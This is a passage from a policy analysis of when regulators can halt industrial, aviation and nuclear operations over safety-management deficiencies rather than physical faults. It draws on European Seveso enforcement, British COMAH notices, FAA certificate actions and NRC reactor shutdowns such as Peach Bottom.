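| Organisational | No detailed section on measures to limit the consequences of an accident | Management |
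| Organisational | Minimum information about the SMS missing, or not adapted to the site's complexity | Management |
| Organisational | No emergency response service, either in-house or under contract | Both |
| Technical | Fire protection equipment missing | Physical |
| Technical | Safety and protection systems missing | Physical |
| Technical | This equipment does not work as designed | Physical |
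| Technical | No alarm for the people living in the risk area | Physical |
| Technical | Measuring and control equipment missing or faulty | Physical |
| Technical | Technical measures in the operator's own documents not carried out | Both |
| Technical | Specific technical conditions of the environmental permit not met | Physical |
| Location | Plant and surroundings still incompatible because the operator has not taken the measures that the authorities required | Both |
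| Location | Operator changes the plant so that safety distances are too short, without updating its documents and informing the authorities | Both |

Five of the 15 grounds concern management alone. Under the third, a Romanian authority could in principle stop a plant in perfect physical condition because nobody had properly analysed its risks. Nothing in OSHA's PSM rule provides nearly as direct a way to stop a plant.

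But these five grounds are mostly about documents, and correspond to the two lower levels of the aviation regulators' scale, "present" and "suitable". None of them covers an SMS that looks complete but that everyone at the plant ignores. If our petrol depot has a well-written procedure for testing alarms but never follows it, none of the organisational grounds applies. The authority would have to wait until an alarm stopped working, which is a technical ground. So the Romanian list makes management deficiencies easier to prove by choosing the ones that inspectors can check by reading documents.

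The criteria also allow some flexibility. An operator whose safety equipment is out of order can avoid a prohibition by showing that the fault is temporary and that other measures compensate for it, but there is no similar exception for a missing risk analysis. Romanian authorities must also avoid impairing the operator's business without justification, which could be a reason to stop one installation instead of a whole site.

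To reopen, the operator first fixes the deficiencies, which it may do while the prohibition is in force, and then sends the authorities a letter with evidence. They examine the evidence, visiting the site if necessary, and propose either to end the prohibition or to continue it. The operator can go to court at any point. Once the order is in place, the burden of proof shifts to the operator, who must show that the plant now meets the criteria. A photograph and a test might be enough to show that a missing fire pump has been installed. The evidence for correcting a management deficiency is a new document, which the operator can probably produce faster than it can install a pump, but which is weaker evidence that the plant is safer.

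Norway's authorities share a joint procedure that is not public, though Domján reports its main points. An authority uses it when it finds obviously inadequate measures, and the aim is for the authorities to reach the same view of a case, follow it up and prohibit operation when necessary. It lists five kinds of warning sign:

- serious deviations in the management system
- extensive organisational or technical changes that seem to affect safety
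- deficiencies that the operator has not fixed by the deadline
- serious incidents
- serious messages of concern

The first can be purely a management deficiency, and so can the second when the change is organisational, such as halving the maintenance staff. Norway's list comes closer than Romania's to judging how an organisation actually works. But it is vague, because several of its items depend on how "serious" is interpreted, as Article 19 does.

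Slovakia reported that it can prohibit operation only if there is an imminent threat to people, the environment or property, or if the operator has failed to remedy serious violations or deficiencies. Finland reported that it usually sets a deadline, then imposes a fine, and only then prohibits operation. Both countries can halt operation without an imminent danger, but only after the operator has had a chance to fix the problem.

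### What happened in court

Operators have challenged several of these orders. Domján's survey briefly describes cases that officials chose to mention, so it does not show how often authorities win.

In Hungary, inspectors at a fertiliser plant noticed a smell and found dead birds around a process tank that was leaking hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas. The authority shut the process down safely on the spot and prohibited the use of the equipment until the operator had repaired it. The operator sued, but the court upheld the order. In Bulgaria, an accident at a high-hazard site led to an inspection, a review of the site's permit and eventually the revocation of the permit, which the Supreme Administrative Court upheld.

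In another Hungarian case, the authority decided to revoke a plant's permit, and so close all of it, because the plant had aged badly and lacked the staff and equipment to operate safely. Although the authority alleged both physical and management deficiencies, the court annulled the decision for insufficient proof, and the plant kept running. The hydrogen sulphide leak at the fertiliser plant was obvious, whereas "too old and badly staffed" is a general judgement. The authority had also stopped only one piece of equipment at the fertiliser plant, while here it tried to close a whole plant. Judges may well want more proof for a larger shutdown.

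In a milder case, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court struck down most of the new conditions that the authority had attached to a site's permit, because the authority had given no reasons for them and the criteria behind them were unclear. A country without written criteria is more exposed to such rulings.

In 2019, a regional court in Italy suspended an order to halt operations. The operator was in financial crisis but could show that it had already started the work the authority had asked for. Suspending the order makes sense if the purpose of a halt is to get the problem fixed. It also means that a company can sometimes keep operating even if it starts the work late, as long as it starts before the judge considers the case.

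The best example of a halt over paperwork concerned a petrochemical site that was handling dangerous substances before the authority had approved its safety report. Inspectors prohibited its operation, and the operator later obtained the approval and continued operating. This seems to be the case in which Croatia's environment ministry rejected the operator's appeal and confirmed the inspectors' decision. In Domján's account, nothing was leaking and nobody had identified a particular danger. But the site needed the approval before handling the substances, so the order resembles the PSM rule's conditions for new facilities. The case is weaker evidence that an authority could stop an approved plant because its SMS had since deteriorated.

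Court cases can also take a long time. Two of the Dutch companies that stopped part of their operations challenged the prohibition. One lost after several years and the other withdrew its challenge. Of three Norwegian sites that received orders, two satisfied the authority and the third closed after a long dispute.

### Why officials want a physical deficiency

A Belgian official told Domján that it would be very difficult to prohibit a plant from operating for procedural deficiencies alone, because there has to be "a real, tangible safety problem, not just a paper problem". According to the same comments, the authority considers prohibition or prosecution only after tougher supervision, such as frequent inspections or formal declarations from top managers, has failed. It would not prohibit operation over one specific deficiency, but might do so for "very poor performers", which typically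 have many technical and managerial problems at once.

Belgium's approach is close to responsive regulation, since a company's response to earlier measures matters more than any single fault. But a Belgian inspector would apparently still expect to find something physically wrong before shutting a company down, even if it had ignored many warnings about its SMS.

German officials would not base an order on "soft skill deficiencies" such as a lack of competence, because these are hard to demonstrate in court. They mostly use technical deficiencies and have outside experts write a report on each case. After an incident, they prohibit operation of the installation until the operator has taken technical measures to prevent another accident. This almost always works without a court case. An Italian official said that judges and lawyers find questions about safety management systems hard to handle,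 so prosecutors usually leave them to the safety authority. A Dutch official said that courts find it difficult to decide when a major accident could happen and which measures are necessary.

These officials have to convince a judge, and a physical defect such as a corroded pipe is more convincing than an organisation chart. None of them said that management deficiencies are harmless. Missing documents can also mislead, as they did in the 110 citations against BP at Texas City that OSHA withdrew.

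Authorities that wait for physical evidence halt operations late. In Hungary, the gas had already escaped when inspectors found the dead birds. A management deficiency often exists for years before it causes a leak, so an authority that cannot act on the deficiency misses the easiest opportunity to prevent the accident. Written criteria like Romania's might help, since a court could then check whether a risk analysis exists instead of judging whether managers are competent. But Romania adopted its order less than three months before the survey, and none of the reported cases tested it.

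A fine is easier to defend than a prohibition of operation when the failing is in management. The Dutch respondent mentioned a recent case in which a court fined a company for not taking enough measures and fined its director and safety manager personally.

### Improvement and prohibition notices in Britain

Britain kept its version of the Seveso rules, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), or COMAH, after it left the EU. Regulation 23 repeats Article 19 almost word for word, including the duty to consider ignored inspection findings. It adds that the authority must act through a written notice that gives reasons and a starting date. The earlier COMAH rules applied to around 950 sites when the government's business department, BIS, reviewed them in *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013). BIS described the duty to prohibit operation under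 those rules as covering a serious deficiency "in hazard management and controls", which suggests that the government understood it to include management.

In England, the authority is the Environment Agency acting jointly with either the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, or the nuclear regulator. According to the Environment Agency's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, updated in April 2026, HSE or the nuclear regulator normally leads on the safety of people and the agency on the environment.

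Most problems do not lead to a prohibition. According to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, inspectors send the operator a report within four weeks and ask it to explain in writing how it will deal with each breach. If the operator fails to comply, the authority will "most probably" take enforcement action. At lower-tier sites, inspectors concentrate on whether the SMS and prevention policy work in practice. After an accident, investigators try to trace each technical failing to the management system. The authority also charges operators by the hour for inspections, investigations and enforcement, so leaving a fault unfixed costs the company money even without a fine.

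When inspectors do take formal action, they can choose among three kinds of notice. Two come from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which also applies to ordinary workplaces.

| Notice | What the authority has to find | What the operator must do | Does an appeal suspend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement notice | A breach of safety law that is continuing or likely to be repeated | Fix it by a set date, at least 21 days away | Yes, automatically |
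| Prohibition notice under the 1974 Act | A risk of serious personal injury, with or without a breach | Stop the activity, at once or from a set date | Only if the tribunal orders it |
| Prohibition under COMAH | Seriously deficient measures, or documents not submitted on time | Stop all or part of the site from the date in the notice | Only if the tribunal orders it |

The test for an ordinary prohibition notice is much easier to meet than OSHA's test for a court order. HSE's *Types of notice* notes that the risk no longer has to be "imminent". A management deficiency can also help to prove the risk. According to the same guide, the lack of an expected precaution, such as properly qualified staff, may justify a prohibition if nothing else is reducing the danger.

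When a dangerous activity stems from wider management failings, such as poor maintenance procedures, HSE's guide suggests that the inspector stop the activity with a prohibition notice and address the failings with an improvement notice.

Suppose one tank at the petrol depot has a broken alarm, and the depot has no system for testing any of its alarms. The inspector could issue a prohibition notice against filling that tank until the alarm works, and an improvement notice giving the depot two months to set up regular tests. If the depot appeals against both, the tank stays out of use but the improvement notice is suspended. If all the alarms work and only the tests are missing, the inspector would probably issue an improvement notice alone. The depot would then keep operating, unless the authority was willing to call its measures seriously deficient under COMAH.

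An improvement notice is also a rather weak tool for enforcing an SMS. It can require a company to have a suitable maintenance system in place by a certain date, but it cannot require the company to keep a machine guard in good condition from then on, because that duty has no end point. If the depot sets up its alarm tests to comply with the notice and drops them a year later, the inspector has to start again.

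If interrupting a process halfway would be risky, as at a refinery, the inspector can delay when a prohibition notice takes effect so that the operator has time to shut down safely.

### What evidence can overturn a notice

An operator can appeal against a British notice to an employment tribunal, which can confirm, change or cancel the notice. The leading case on what the tribunal may consider is the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Ltd* (2018).

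In April 2013, inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea. They thought corrosion had weakened the stairways and gratings leading to the helicopter deck so badly that someone could fall through. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. The lead inspector served a prohibition notice, and Chevron appealed. In July, Chevron had the metal removed and tested. All of it passed the British strength standard except the panel the inspector had hit, which was too damaged to assess.

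The inspector argued that the tribunal should ignore these results, since he could not have known them when he served the notice. On the evidence available in April 2013, the tribunal would have confirmed the notice with changes. With the test results, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury, so it cancelled the notice. The Scottish appeal court agreed, although an English court had earlier taken the opposite view of the law.

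The UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with Chevron. It held that a tribunal may use any evidence about conditions when the inspector served the notice, including evidence that came to light afterwards. The court reasoned that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal must decide whether the risk existed. Otherwise an employer might have to do unnecessary repairs, suffer damage to its reputation and face prosecution over a danger that was never there. The court did not criticise the inspector, who had to decide quickly with limited information.

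The judgment still lets inspectors act before an appeal is decided, because the notice normally stays in force during the appeal. A mistaken prohibition can therefore last a long time. The expert report on Chevron's metal is dated March 2014, 11 months after the notice. The court saw this risk as an incentive for employers to keep good systems, since a company that can quickly show its equipment is safe is less likely to face disruption.

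For management deficiencies, the effect of later evidence on an appeal probably depends on which notice the authority uses. Under the 1974 Act, the tribunal considers the risk of injury. If an inspector infers a risk from missing maintenance records, later tests showing that the equipment was sound can get the notice cancelled. COMAH prohibitions use the same appeal route, so the tribunal can presumably consider later evidence too. But it would be deciding whether the operator's measures were seriously deficient on the day of the notice, and a later strength test would not change the fact that the operator had no system for checking the equipment.

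## Suspending or revoking an aviation certificate

An airline needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly passengers or cargo for hire. The FAA can stop the whole business on its own authority by suspending or revoking that certificate. It does not have to find anything wrong with an aircraft first, so a management deficiency could in principle be enough. But in practice the FAA mostly fines companies, and when it does shut one down, it relies on specific violations rather than on bad management alone.

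The power to suspend or revoke a certificate gives the FAA much more leverage than a fine does. The agency's 2022 scale set the maximum fine for an ordinary violation at $37,377 for a large company and $14,950 for a small one. A charter airline with annual revenue of $20 million loses about $55,000 in revenue for each day it is grounded, and it still has to pay for its aircraft and staff.

### From counselling to revocation

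In 2015 the FAA adopted what it now calls the Compliance Program, under which inspectors try to correct problems cooperatively before punishing anyone. The FAA's enforcement policy, Order 2150.3C (FAA, 2022), sets out the resulting range of responses.

| Response | When the FAA uses it | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance action | The company is willing and able to comply | It agrees to fix the cause, for example with training or new procedures |
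| Administrative action | Cooperation alone would not fix the problem, but legal action is unnecessary | It gets a warning notice or a letter recording what it has agreed to correct |
| Civil penalty | The usual legal sanction for a company | It pays and keeps flying |
| Fixed suspension | The FAA wants to deter violations, and safety outweighs the disruption | It stops for a set period |
| Indefinite suspension | The FAA doubts that the company is qualified, or the company will not cooperate | It stops until it has satisfied the FAA |
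| Revocation | The company is not qualified to hold the certificate | It stops and has to apply for a new certificate |

Suppose that in 2028, when the charter airline with the gusty runway from the first section must have an SMS, an inspector visits and finds that nobody has opened the pilots' confidential reports for a year.

The inspector can choose a compliance action if the airline accepts responsibility, shares information openly and has the money, staff and knowledge to fix the fault. The two sides agree on a remedy, such as having a safety manager read the reports every week. The inspector later checks that the airline has carried it out, and the case ends without a penalty.

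If the airline never appoints the manager, FAA staff must recommend legal enforcement. If it appoints one but reports still accumulate, the inspector can agree to a different remedy.

FAA staff must also refer a case to the agency's lawyers if the violation was intentional or reckless, or if it created an unacceptable risk that milder measures could not address. They can choose whether to refer repeated violations, and they look for signs that the company is unwilling or unable to comply, such as a failure to invest in compliance or an "inadequate safety culture".

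Poor management can therefore move a case up the scale even if every aircraft is sound, but only if there has been a violation. If an inspector merely thinks a company's practices could be safer, the FAA can recommend improvements, but the company can refuse them without penalty.

When a case reaches legal enforcement, the FAA generally suspends the certificates of individuals but fines companies, because grounding an airline disrupts service to the public. A pilot who carelessly flies too low over a town faces a suspension of 90 to 150 days, while a large airline that carelessly commits an equally severe violation faces a fine of $20,500 to $28,500. Before suspending or revoking an airline's certificate, the FAA checks whether the military uses the airline, so that the Defense Department can arrange other transport. The FAA will still suspend a company's certificate when safety requires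 it, and may do so because earlier fines did not work.

The FAA can also defer a suspension, meaning that it proposes one but does not impose it if the company fixes the fault by a deadline. The violation still stays on the company's record. This seems well suited to an airline with a weak SMS, because it puts serious pressure on the airline without disrupting passengers' flights.

### Ordinary and emergency orders

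The federal statute *49 USC 44709*, reproduced by OpenJurist, allows the FAA to amend, suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides after an investigation that safety and the public interest require this. The FAA must tell the company its reasons and, except in an emergency, let the company respond before acting. *FAA Enforcement Process*, a guide from the repair station trade association ARSA, advises companies to request the evidence and then an informal meeting with an FAA lawyer.

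The company can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that also investigates accidents. A judge at the Board hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to the full Board. The Board can uphold the order, reverse it or replace it with a fine. An ordinary order has no effect during the appeal, so the company can keep flying.

An emergency order takes effect at once. The company has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the Board must decide within five days. If the Board finds no emergency, the company can fly again while its appeal continues. Otherwise it stays on the ground until the Board decides the whole case, which should take at most 60 days. A 60-day grounding would cost the charter airline with $20 million in revenue up to $3.3 million in sales.

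The FAA uses the term "emergency" much more broadly than OSHA uses "imminent danger." It generally issues emergency orders when a company could otherwise keep flying and either lacks the qualifications for its certificate or has given the agency reasonable doubts about them. It also issues them against companies that refuse to cooperate. The FAA does not have to show that an accident is likely in the next few months.

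This power can do a lot of damage when the FAA's evidence is weak. AviationPros' *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate "Short on Proof"* (2009) describes the case of Air Trek, a Florida air ambulance company with no violations in thirty years. The FAA grounded the company with an emergency suspension in May 2008, then replaced the suspension with a revocation in June. The FAA initially made 38 factual allegations and alleged 14 violations, but it had withdrawn most of them by the fourth day of the hearing. In April 2009, the NTSB agreed with its judge that the FAA had not shown that Air Trek was unqualified.

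Although the FAA had failed to prove its main charge, the Board only reduced Air Trek's revocation to an indefinite suspension, which would last until the company satisfied the FAA that it could operate safely. By then Air Trek had been grounded for almost a year and, according to its lawyer, had lost millions of dollars. A company can waive the 60-day limit, and Air Trek may have done so. This account comes from the company's side.

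### How an SMS failing could lead to a sanction

Part 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires an SMS, is a safety regulation, so a breach of it can go through every stage described above. However, the FAA seems never to have suspended or revoked a certificate for a Part 5 failing alone. Until 2024 the rule covered only scheduled airlines, which the FAA is probably most reluctant to ground. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence about what the FAA could do to a small charter airline after the 2027 deadline.

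The 2022 scale has no entry for Part 5. When a violation is missing from the scale, FAA staff look for a similar one, and the nearest entries treat an absent programme more severely than a neglected one:

| Violation on the FAA's scale | Severity, from 1 to 3 | Often a sign that the company is unqualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Airline has no training programme | 3 | Yes |
| Airline does not maintain its training programme | 2 | No |
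| Airline has no maintenance and inspection organisation | 3 | Yes |
| Space launch company has no safety organisation | 3 | No |
| Space launch company does not document its safety organisation | 2 | No |

By analogy, an airline with no SMS at all might risk its certificate, while the charter airline with the unread reports would probably pay a fine. If it has 20 pilots and the lapse was careless, a severity of 2 gives a range of $3,500 to $6,500. The FAA starts at the midpoint, $5,000, and goes up if the violation shows an underlying weakness in the company's procedures, as this one does. The agency can count each day as a separate violation, but for careless violations that follow from one omission, its policy would probably limit the total for an airline this size to around $100,000 to $200,000.

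The FAA also judges a violation by what could foreseeably have happened. An airline's skipped inspection is just as serious if the aircraft later turns out to be fine. In Britain, by contrast, Chevron had its prohibition notice cancelled because later tests showed that most of its metal had been strong enough. The American approach suits management deficiencies better, since a company that leaves safety reports unread for a year cannot use the absence of a crash as an excuse.

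A weak SMS could also lead indirectly to revocation or suspension. Existing charter airlines must send the FAA a declaration that they comply with Part 5, and the FAA does not have to accept each SMS before it takes effect. An intentionally false statement generally warrants revocation, even if it is the only offence, so an airline that declares an SMS it knows it does not have could lose its certificate, although the missing SMS alone might only have led to a fine. The FAA can also suspend a company's certificate indefinitely for failing to produce required records or refusing access to its facilities, without having to show that the records would have revealed a danger.

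Two older revocations also did not depend on a faulty aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Revokes AMI Jet Charter's Certificate* reports that AMI let other companies, including one with no US certificate, schedule crews and operate flights under its certificate. The failing was in who managed the flights, but the FAA did not have to judge the quality of anyone's management because the rules clearly require an airline to control its own aircraft and crews.

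The NTSB's *Opinion and Order* in the case of Puerto Rico Air Management upheld a revocation based on a single rule, which requires a charter company to have exclusive use of at least one aircraft. The judge had decided the case without a full hearing. The FAA can evidently close a company without a physical deficiency if the violation is clear enough to prove, and the lack of an aircraft is much easier to prove than a poor safety culture.

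### StarFlite

In the most recent prominent case, the FAA (2026) combined a finding about management with specific violations. On 27 February 2026, it issued an emergency order revoking the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Houston charter company. The FAA alleged that between November 2019 and November 2024, managers had knowingly falsified the training records of at least 10 pilots, including the chief pilot, by recording flight tests and competency checks that never took place. As a result, StarFlite allegedly used unqualified pilots on at least 170 flights.

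The FAA also found that StarFlite lacked qualified managers to ensure safe operations and that its conduct showed disregard for the flying public's safety. The company could appeal to the NTSB. Pearson's *FAA accuses Houston based airplane charter, StarFlite Aviation, of falsifying pilot training* (2026) reports that the company did not answer calls and emails from a Houston television station. Halldale's *FAA Revokes Operator Certificate After Systematic Falsification of Pilot Training Records* (2026) describes emergency revocations as relatively rare.

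The case does not show that bad management alone is enough for a revocation. Even without the finding about managers, the FAA would still have had the 170 flights and the false records, which generally warrant revocation by themselves. It also could not easily have relied on Part 5 before the 2027 deadline. On the other hand, the FAA announced no accident and no fault in StarFlite's aircraft. The danger came from pilots whose skills nobody had checked, though some of them may have flown well.

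The finding about managers probably helped the FAA legally. The last alleged false entry was 15 months old at the time of the order, and the FAA generally has to begin a punitive suspension within six months of a violation. That limit does not apply when the FAA alleges that a company is unqualified. Old violations can therefore still support a revocation if they show that the people in charge are unfit to run an airline.

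A fine would have been a much milder sanction. If the FAA had counted all 170 flights as intentional violations, the 2022 scale would have given a total of $1.6 million (170 × $9,500) to $2.5 million (170 × $14,950). The actual fine would probably have been lower, because the FAA usually has only two years to bring a civil penalty case and many of the flights may have been too old. StarFlite would also have kept its certificate, with the same managers in charge of the training records.

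### Boeing's production cap

The FAA can also limit a company's activity without stopping it, as it did with Boeing. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had taken the panel out for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it. Boeing had no record of the removal, a management deficiency that helps to explain why the bolts were missing.

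The FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Later in January, it separately told Boeing that it would not approve any increase in 737 MAX production until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality control problems. This capped production at 38 aircraft a month. In February, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing its quality and safety systems. It then monitored measures such as parts shortages and the hours workers spent redoing faulty work.

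In October 2025 the FAA raised its cap on Boeing's 737 MAX production to 42 aircraft a month after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. A month earlier it had proposed $3.1 million in fines for hundreds of alleged breaches of quality rules at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems between September 2023 and February 2024. It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who was authorized to approve aircraft, to sign off one that the colleague considered non-compliant.

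The cap could have cost Boeing far more than the fines. If a 737 MAX brings in about $50 million, building four fewer a month delays $200 million of sales each month, more than 60 times the proposed fines. The effect was smaller for most of 2024, when Boeing built fewer than the 38 a month the cap allowed, partly because of a strike. But the cap still gave Boeing a reason to improve its management before trying to build faster.

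The FAA's cap on Boeing's production rate is the best aviation example of a restriction that depended on how a company was managed. Boeing could not get it lifted by repairing one aircraft, because the FAA wanted evidence that the whole production system had improved. However, the FAA imposed the cap only after a panel had come off an aircraft in flight, and it let Boeing continue production at the existing rate. As with new chemical plants, the regulator was more willing to block an expansion than to stop existing work.

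### Whether punishment discourages reporting

The main argument for the Compliance Program is that an SMS needs people to report their own mistakes, and they are less likely to do so if the FAA will punish them. Suppose a pilot accidentally drifts off the assigned altitude. The usual suspension for a careless mistake of this kind is 20 to 60 days, so take 40. If the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out without the pilot's help, the pilot's expected loss is as follows:

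| Pilot's choice | Expected suspension |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | 5% × 40 days = 2 days |
| Report, without protection | 40 days |
| Report, with protection | 0 days |

If reporting a mistake protects a pilot from suspension, even a selfish pilot has a slight incentive to report it. Otherwise, only a very conscientious one would. The FAA offers this protection through a programme that NASA runs. NASA does not reveal who filed a report, and if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it waives the suspension. Other programmes protect airlines that share flight recorder data and airline staff who report through their employer. A company that promptly discloses its own violation and fixes it to the FAA's satisfaction generally avoids enforcement.

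One objection to leniency is that a company can promise to improve after each violation and never build up a record that would justify suspending it. The FAA has tried to prevent this. NASA's programme protects only pilots with no violation in the previous five years, and none of these programmes excuses deliberate misconduct, so StarFlite's managers could not have escaped punishment by reporting themselves. The FAA's lawyers can also consider the past five years of cooperative corrections when they assess a company's attitude.

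These safeguards depend on inspectors recognising when cooperation has failed. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, gives an example from Southwest Airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general had found that the FAA let Southwest fly for nearly two years while many of its aircraft did not comply with weight and balance rules, which matter because a badly loaded aircraft can be hard to control. The inspector general also concluded that the FAA had not effectively overseen the airline's systems for managing safety risks.

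AMI, Air Trek, Puerto Rico Air Management and StarFlite were all charter or air ambulance companies, whereas Southwest and Boeing kept operating. These six cases fit the FAA's stated concern about disrupting service, though they are not a representative sample. A small company with weak management may therefore be more likely to be shut down than a large one whose failings endanger many more people.

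Nobody knows whether the Compliance Program has made flying safer. GAO compared the four years before the programme with the four years after and found that the FAA increasingly used compliance actions instead of enforcement actions. This shows that inspectors followed the new policy, but the figures would have been the same if they had become too lenient. Based on examples, FAA officials generally believed that the programme was working. Only three of the eight offices responsible had started to evaluate its effects, and three others had no plans to, one because the FAA had not told it to. No office was in charge of the whole programme, which also made it harder for offices to share what they had learned.

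GAO recommended that the FAA put someone in charge of the programme and evaluate it, and the FAA agreed. The 2022 version of the FAA's enforcement policy kept the cooperative approach, with at least one exception. In January 2021 the FAA had stopped using compliance and administrative actions for passengers who assault or threaten crew members, and went straight to fines. Leniency has little benefit in these cases, because the crew will report the assault whether or not the passenger does.

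## Nuclear reactors shut down for poor management

In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down without alleging any fault in its equipment. The order is the closest precedent for a halt based on how an organisation was run. At Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio, physical faults had already shut down reactors, and the NRC kept them shut until their owners had also improved their management.

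### Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling and had to stay down.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) lists the findings behind the order. For at least five months, control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or neglected their duties, particularly on the night shift. The managers in charge of the shifts and the plant managers above them either knew and condoned this or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that operators had also played video games and at times left the control room area unattended.

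Thomas Murley, who ran the NRC's reactor office, told members of Congress in February 1988 that the NRC could no longer find "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, so it had concluded that continued operation was an immediate threat to the public. (The NRC filed his briefing with an earlier memo, Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*.) Murley gave no estimate of how likely an accident was. A regulator can meet this test much more easily than OSHA's test of imminent danger, because doubt about the operator is enough.

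Philadelphia Electric later broke the order down into nine issues, which the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) reproduces. They include operators' complacency about procedures, managers who tolerated the sleeping, a quality assurance programme that missed it, and poor communication between departments. None of the nine is an equipment fault, although GAO's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed* notes that the NRC also told the company to reduce its backlog of maintenance repairs.

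It is less clear that poor management alone would have been enough to shut the plant down. In June 1986 the NRC had already concluded that managers at Peach Bottom were not effectively involved in improving operations, and it had proposed a $200,000 penalty for errors that it linked to operators' complacency, but the plant kept running. It had also kept running a year earlier, after an inspector saw an operator at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he was only pretending to be asleep, to fool the inspector.

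In 1987 the NRC had evidence that sleeping on duty was widespread among operators at Peach Bottom and that managers let it continue. Sleeping operators are a concrete hazard because a reactor needs someone awake to respond when something goes wrong. The case is therefore a precedent for halting operation even when no equipment is broken, but not for halting it over a badly written procedure.

### What Philadelphia Electric had to change

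The order required a detailed plan for safe operation, which the NRC had to approve before it would consider a restart. The NRC did not approve the company's first plan, from August 1987. It could not see how the proposed remedies would deal with the causes, and Murley said the plan did not acknowledge that corporate management had failed to recognise the problems.

Retraining the operators would not have been enough. The NRC's list of management failures, filed with Gutierrez's memo, describes shift work as a dead-end career, with too few staff and too much overtime. The company had discouraged its quality assurance staff from identifying problems with management. Senior executives were more interested in new projects than in the daily problems of existing plants.

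As part of the eventual changes, the chairman and the president retired in March 1988, and the company put all its nuclear work under one executive with no other duties. Previously, the same departments had supported its nuclear, fossil-fuel and hydroelectric plants. According to notes from a commissioner's visit, filed with Stello's paper, about half of the new managers came from outside the company, and the company began to promote people for performance instead of seniority.

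The NRC accepted the revised plan in October 1988. In April 1989 its commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports. The halt had lasted just over two years. The NRC lifted the order even though its inspectors had told the visiting commissioner a month earlier that attitudes throughout the organisation would take more time to change. The inspectors had also said that they saw no significant obstacle to a restart.

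### Millstone

Millstone had three reactors. Unit 1 had been shut down since late 1995. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Unit 2 shut down in February 1996 because of problems with screens in a sump inside the reactor building, and Unit 3 followed in March because of a problem with an isolation valve. In June the NRC moved all three to a category of plants that needed the Commission's approval to restart.

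The NRC then issued two orders about how the owner, Northeast Utilities, ran the site. The first, in August 1996, required outsiders to verify that the company had found and fixed its design problems and was properly controlling its design records. These records state what each safety system has to be able to do. If a company replaces an emergency pump with a weaker one and doesn't update the drawings, engineers may later approve a change that relies on the old pump's capacity.

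The second order, in October, addressed the treatment of employees who raised safety concerns. The NRC (1996) announced that its review had found the work environment and management failures to be the main reasons for the continuing problems. The company had to write a comprehensive plan for handling such concerns and accept independent oversight of it. One past failing the NRC cited was that the company had not protected employees from discrimination when they spoke up.

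Little Harbor Consultants took on the oversight. In May 1998 the Commission agreed that Northeast Utilities had made enough progress on three organisational matters for Unit 3 to move towards a restart: employee concerns, its backlog of unfinished work, and oversight and quality assurance. Some technical issues were still open, and the Commission considered the restart separately in June. Unit 2 did not restart until 1999, more than three years after it shut down, and Unit 1 never restarted. The company could presumably have repaired a valve much faster, so the wider problems with design and management probably caused most of the delay.

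The order on employee concerns ended in 1999. In a published vote (NRC, 1999), one commissioner cited seven months of sustained good performance with minimal help from the consultants.

### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel head of the reactor vessel. The head is part of the barrier that keeps hot, pressurised water around the nuclear fuel. The hole had not caused an accident, but it was an extremely serious physical deficiency.

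Eight days after the discovery, the NRC sent the owner, FirstEnergy, a letter confirming the company's agreement not to restart the plant without NRC approval, so the NRC did not need a shutdown order. A special panel took over supervision of the plant in May 2002 (NRC, 2004).

FirstEnergy could not get approval to restart Davis-Besse just by replacing the damaged part. The NRC had identified "organizational effectiveness and human performance" as one of the main causes of the corrosion, so its panel wanted to know whether the same organisation would miss the next problem. FirstEnergy commissioned an outside review, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). The panel added safety culture to its restart checklist, alongside the repairs.

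The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, two years after the discovery. In *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, the panel's chairman, Grobe, also recommended an order requiring annual independent assessments of operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture for the next five years. FirstEnergy later met the terms of the order.

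Davis-Besse and Millstone are weaker precedents than Peach Bottom for stopping an operation over its management, because their reactors were already shut down and the NRC only had to block the restart. But they are good evidence that a management deficiency can greatly prolong a shutdown that began with a physical deficiency.

### The Action Matrix

Since 2000 the NRC has used a graded system, the Action Matrix, to decide how closely to supervise each plant. It replaced periodic ratings and a watch list. *Reactor Oversight Process*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, criticises the old system for doing little besides observing. Dresden, a plant in Illinois, was on the watch list for nearly eight of the old system's last ten years.

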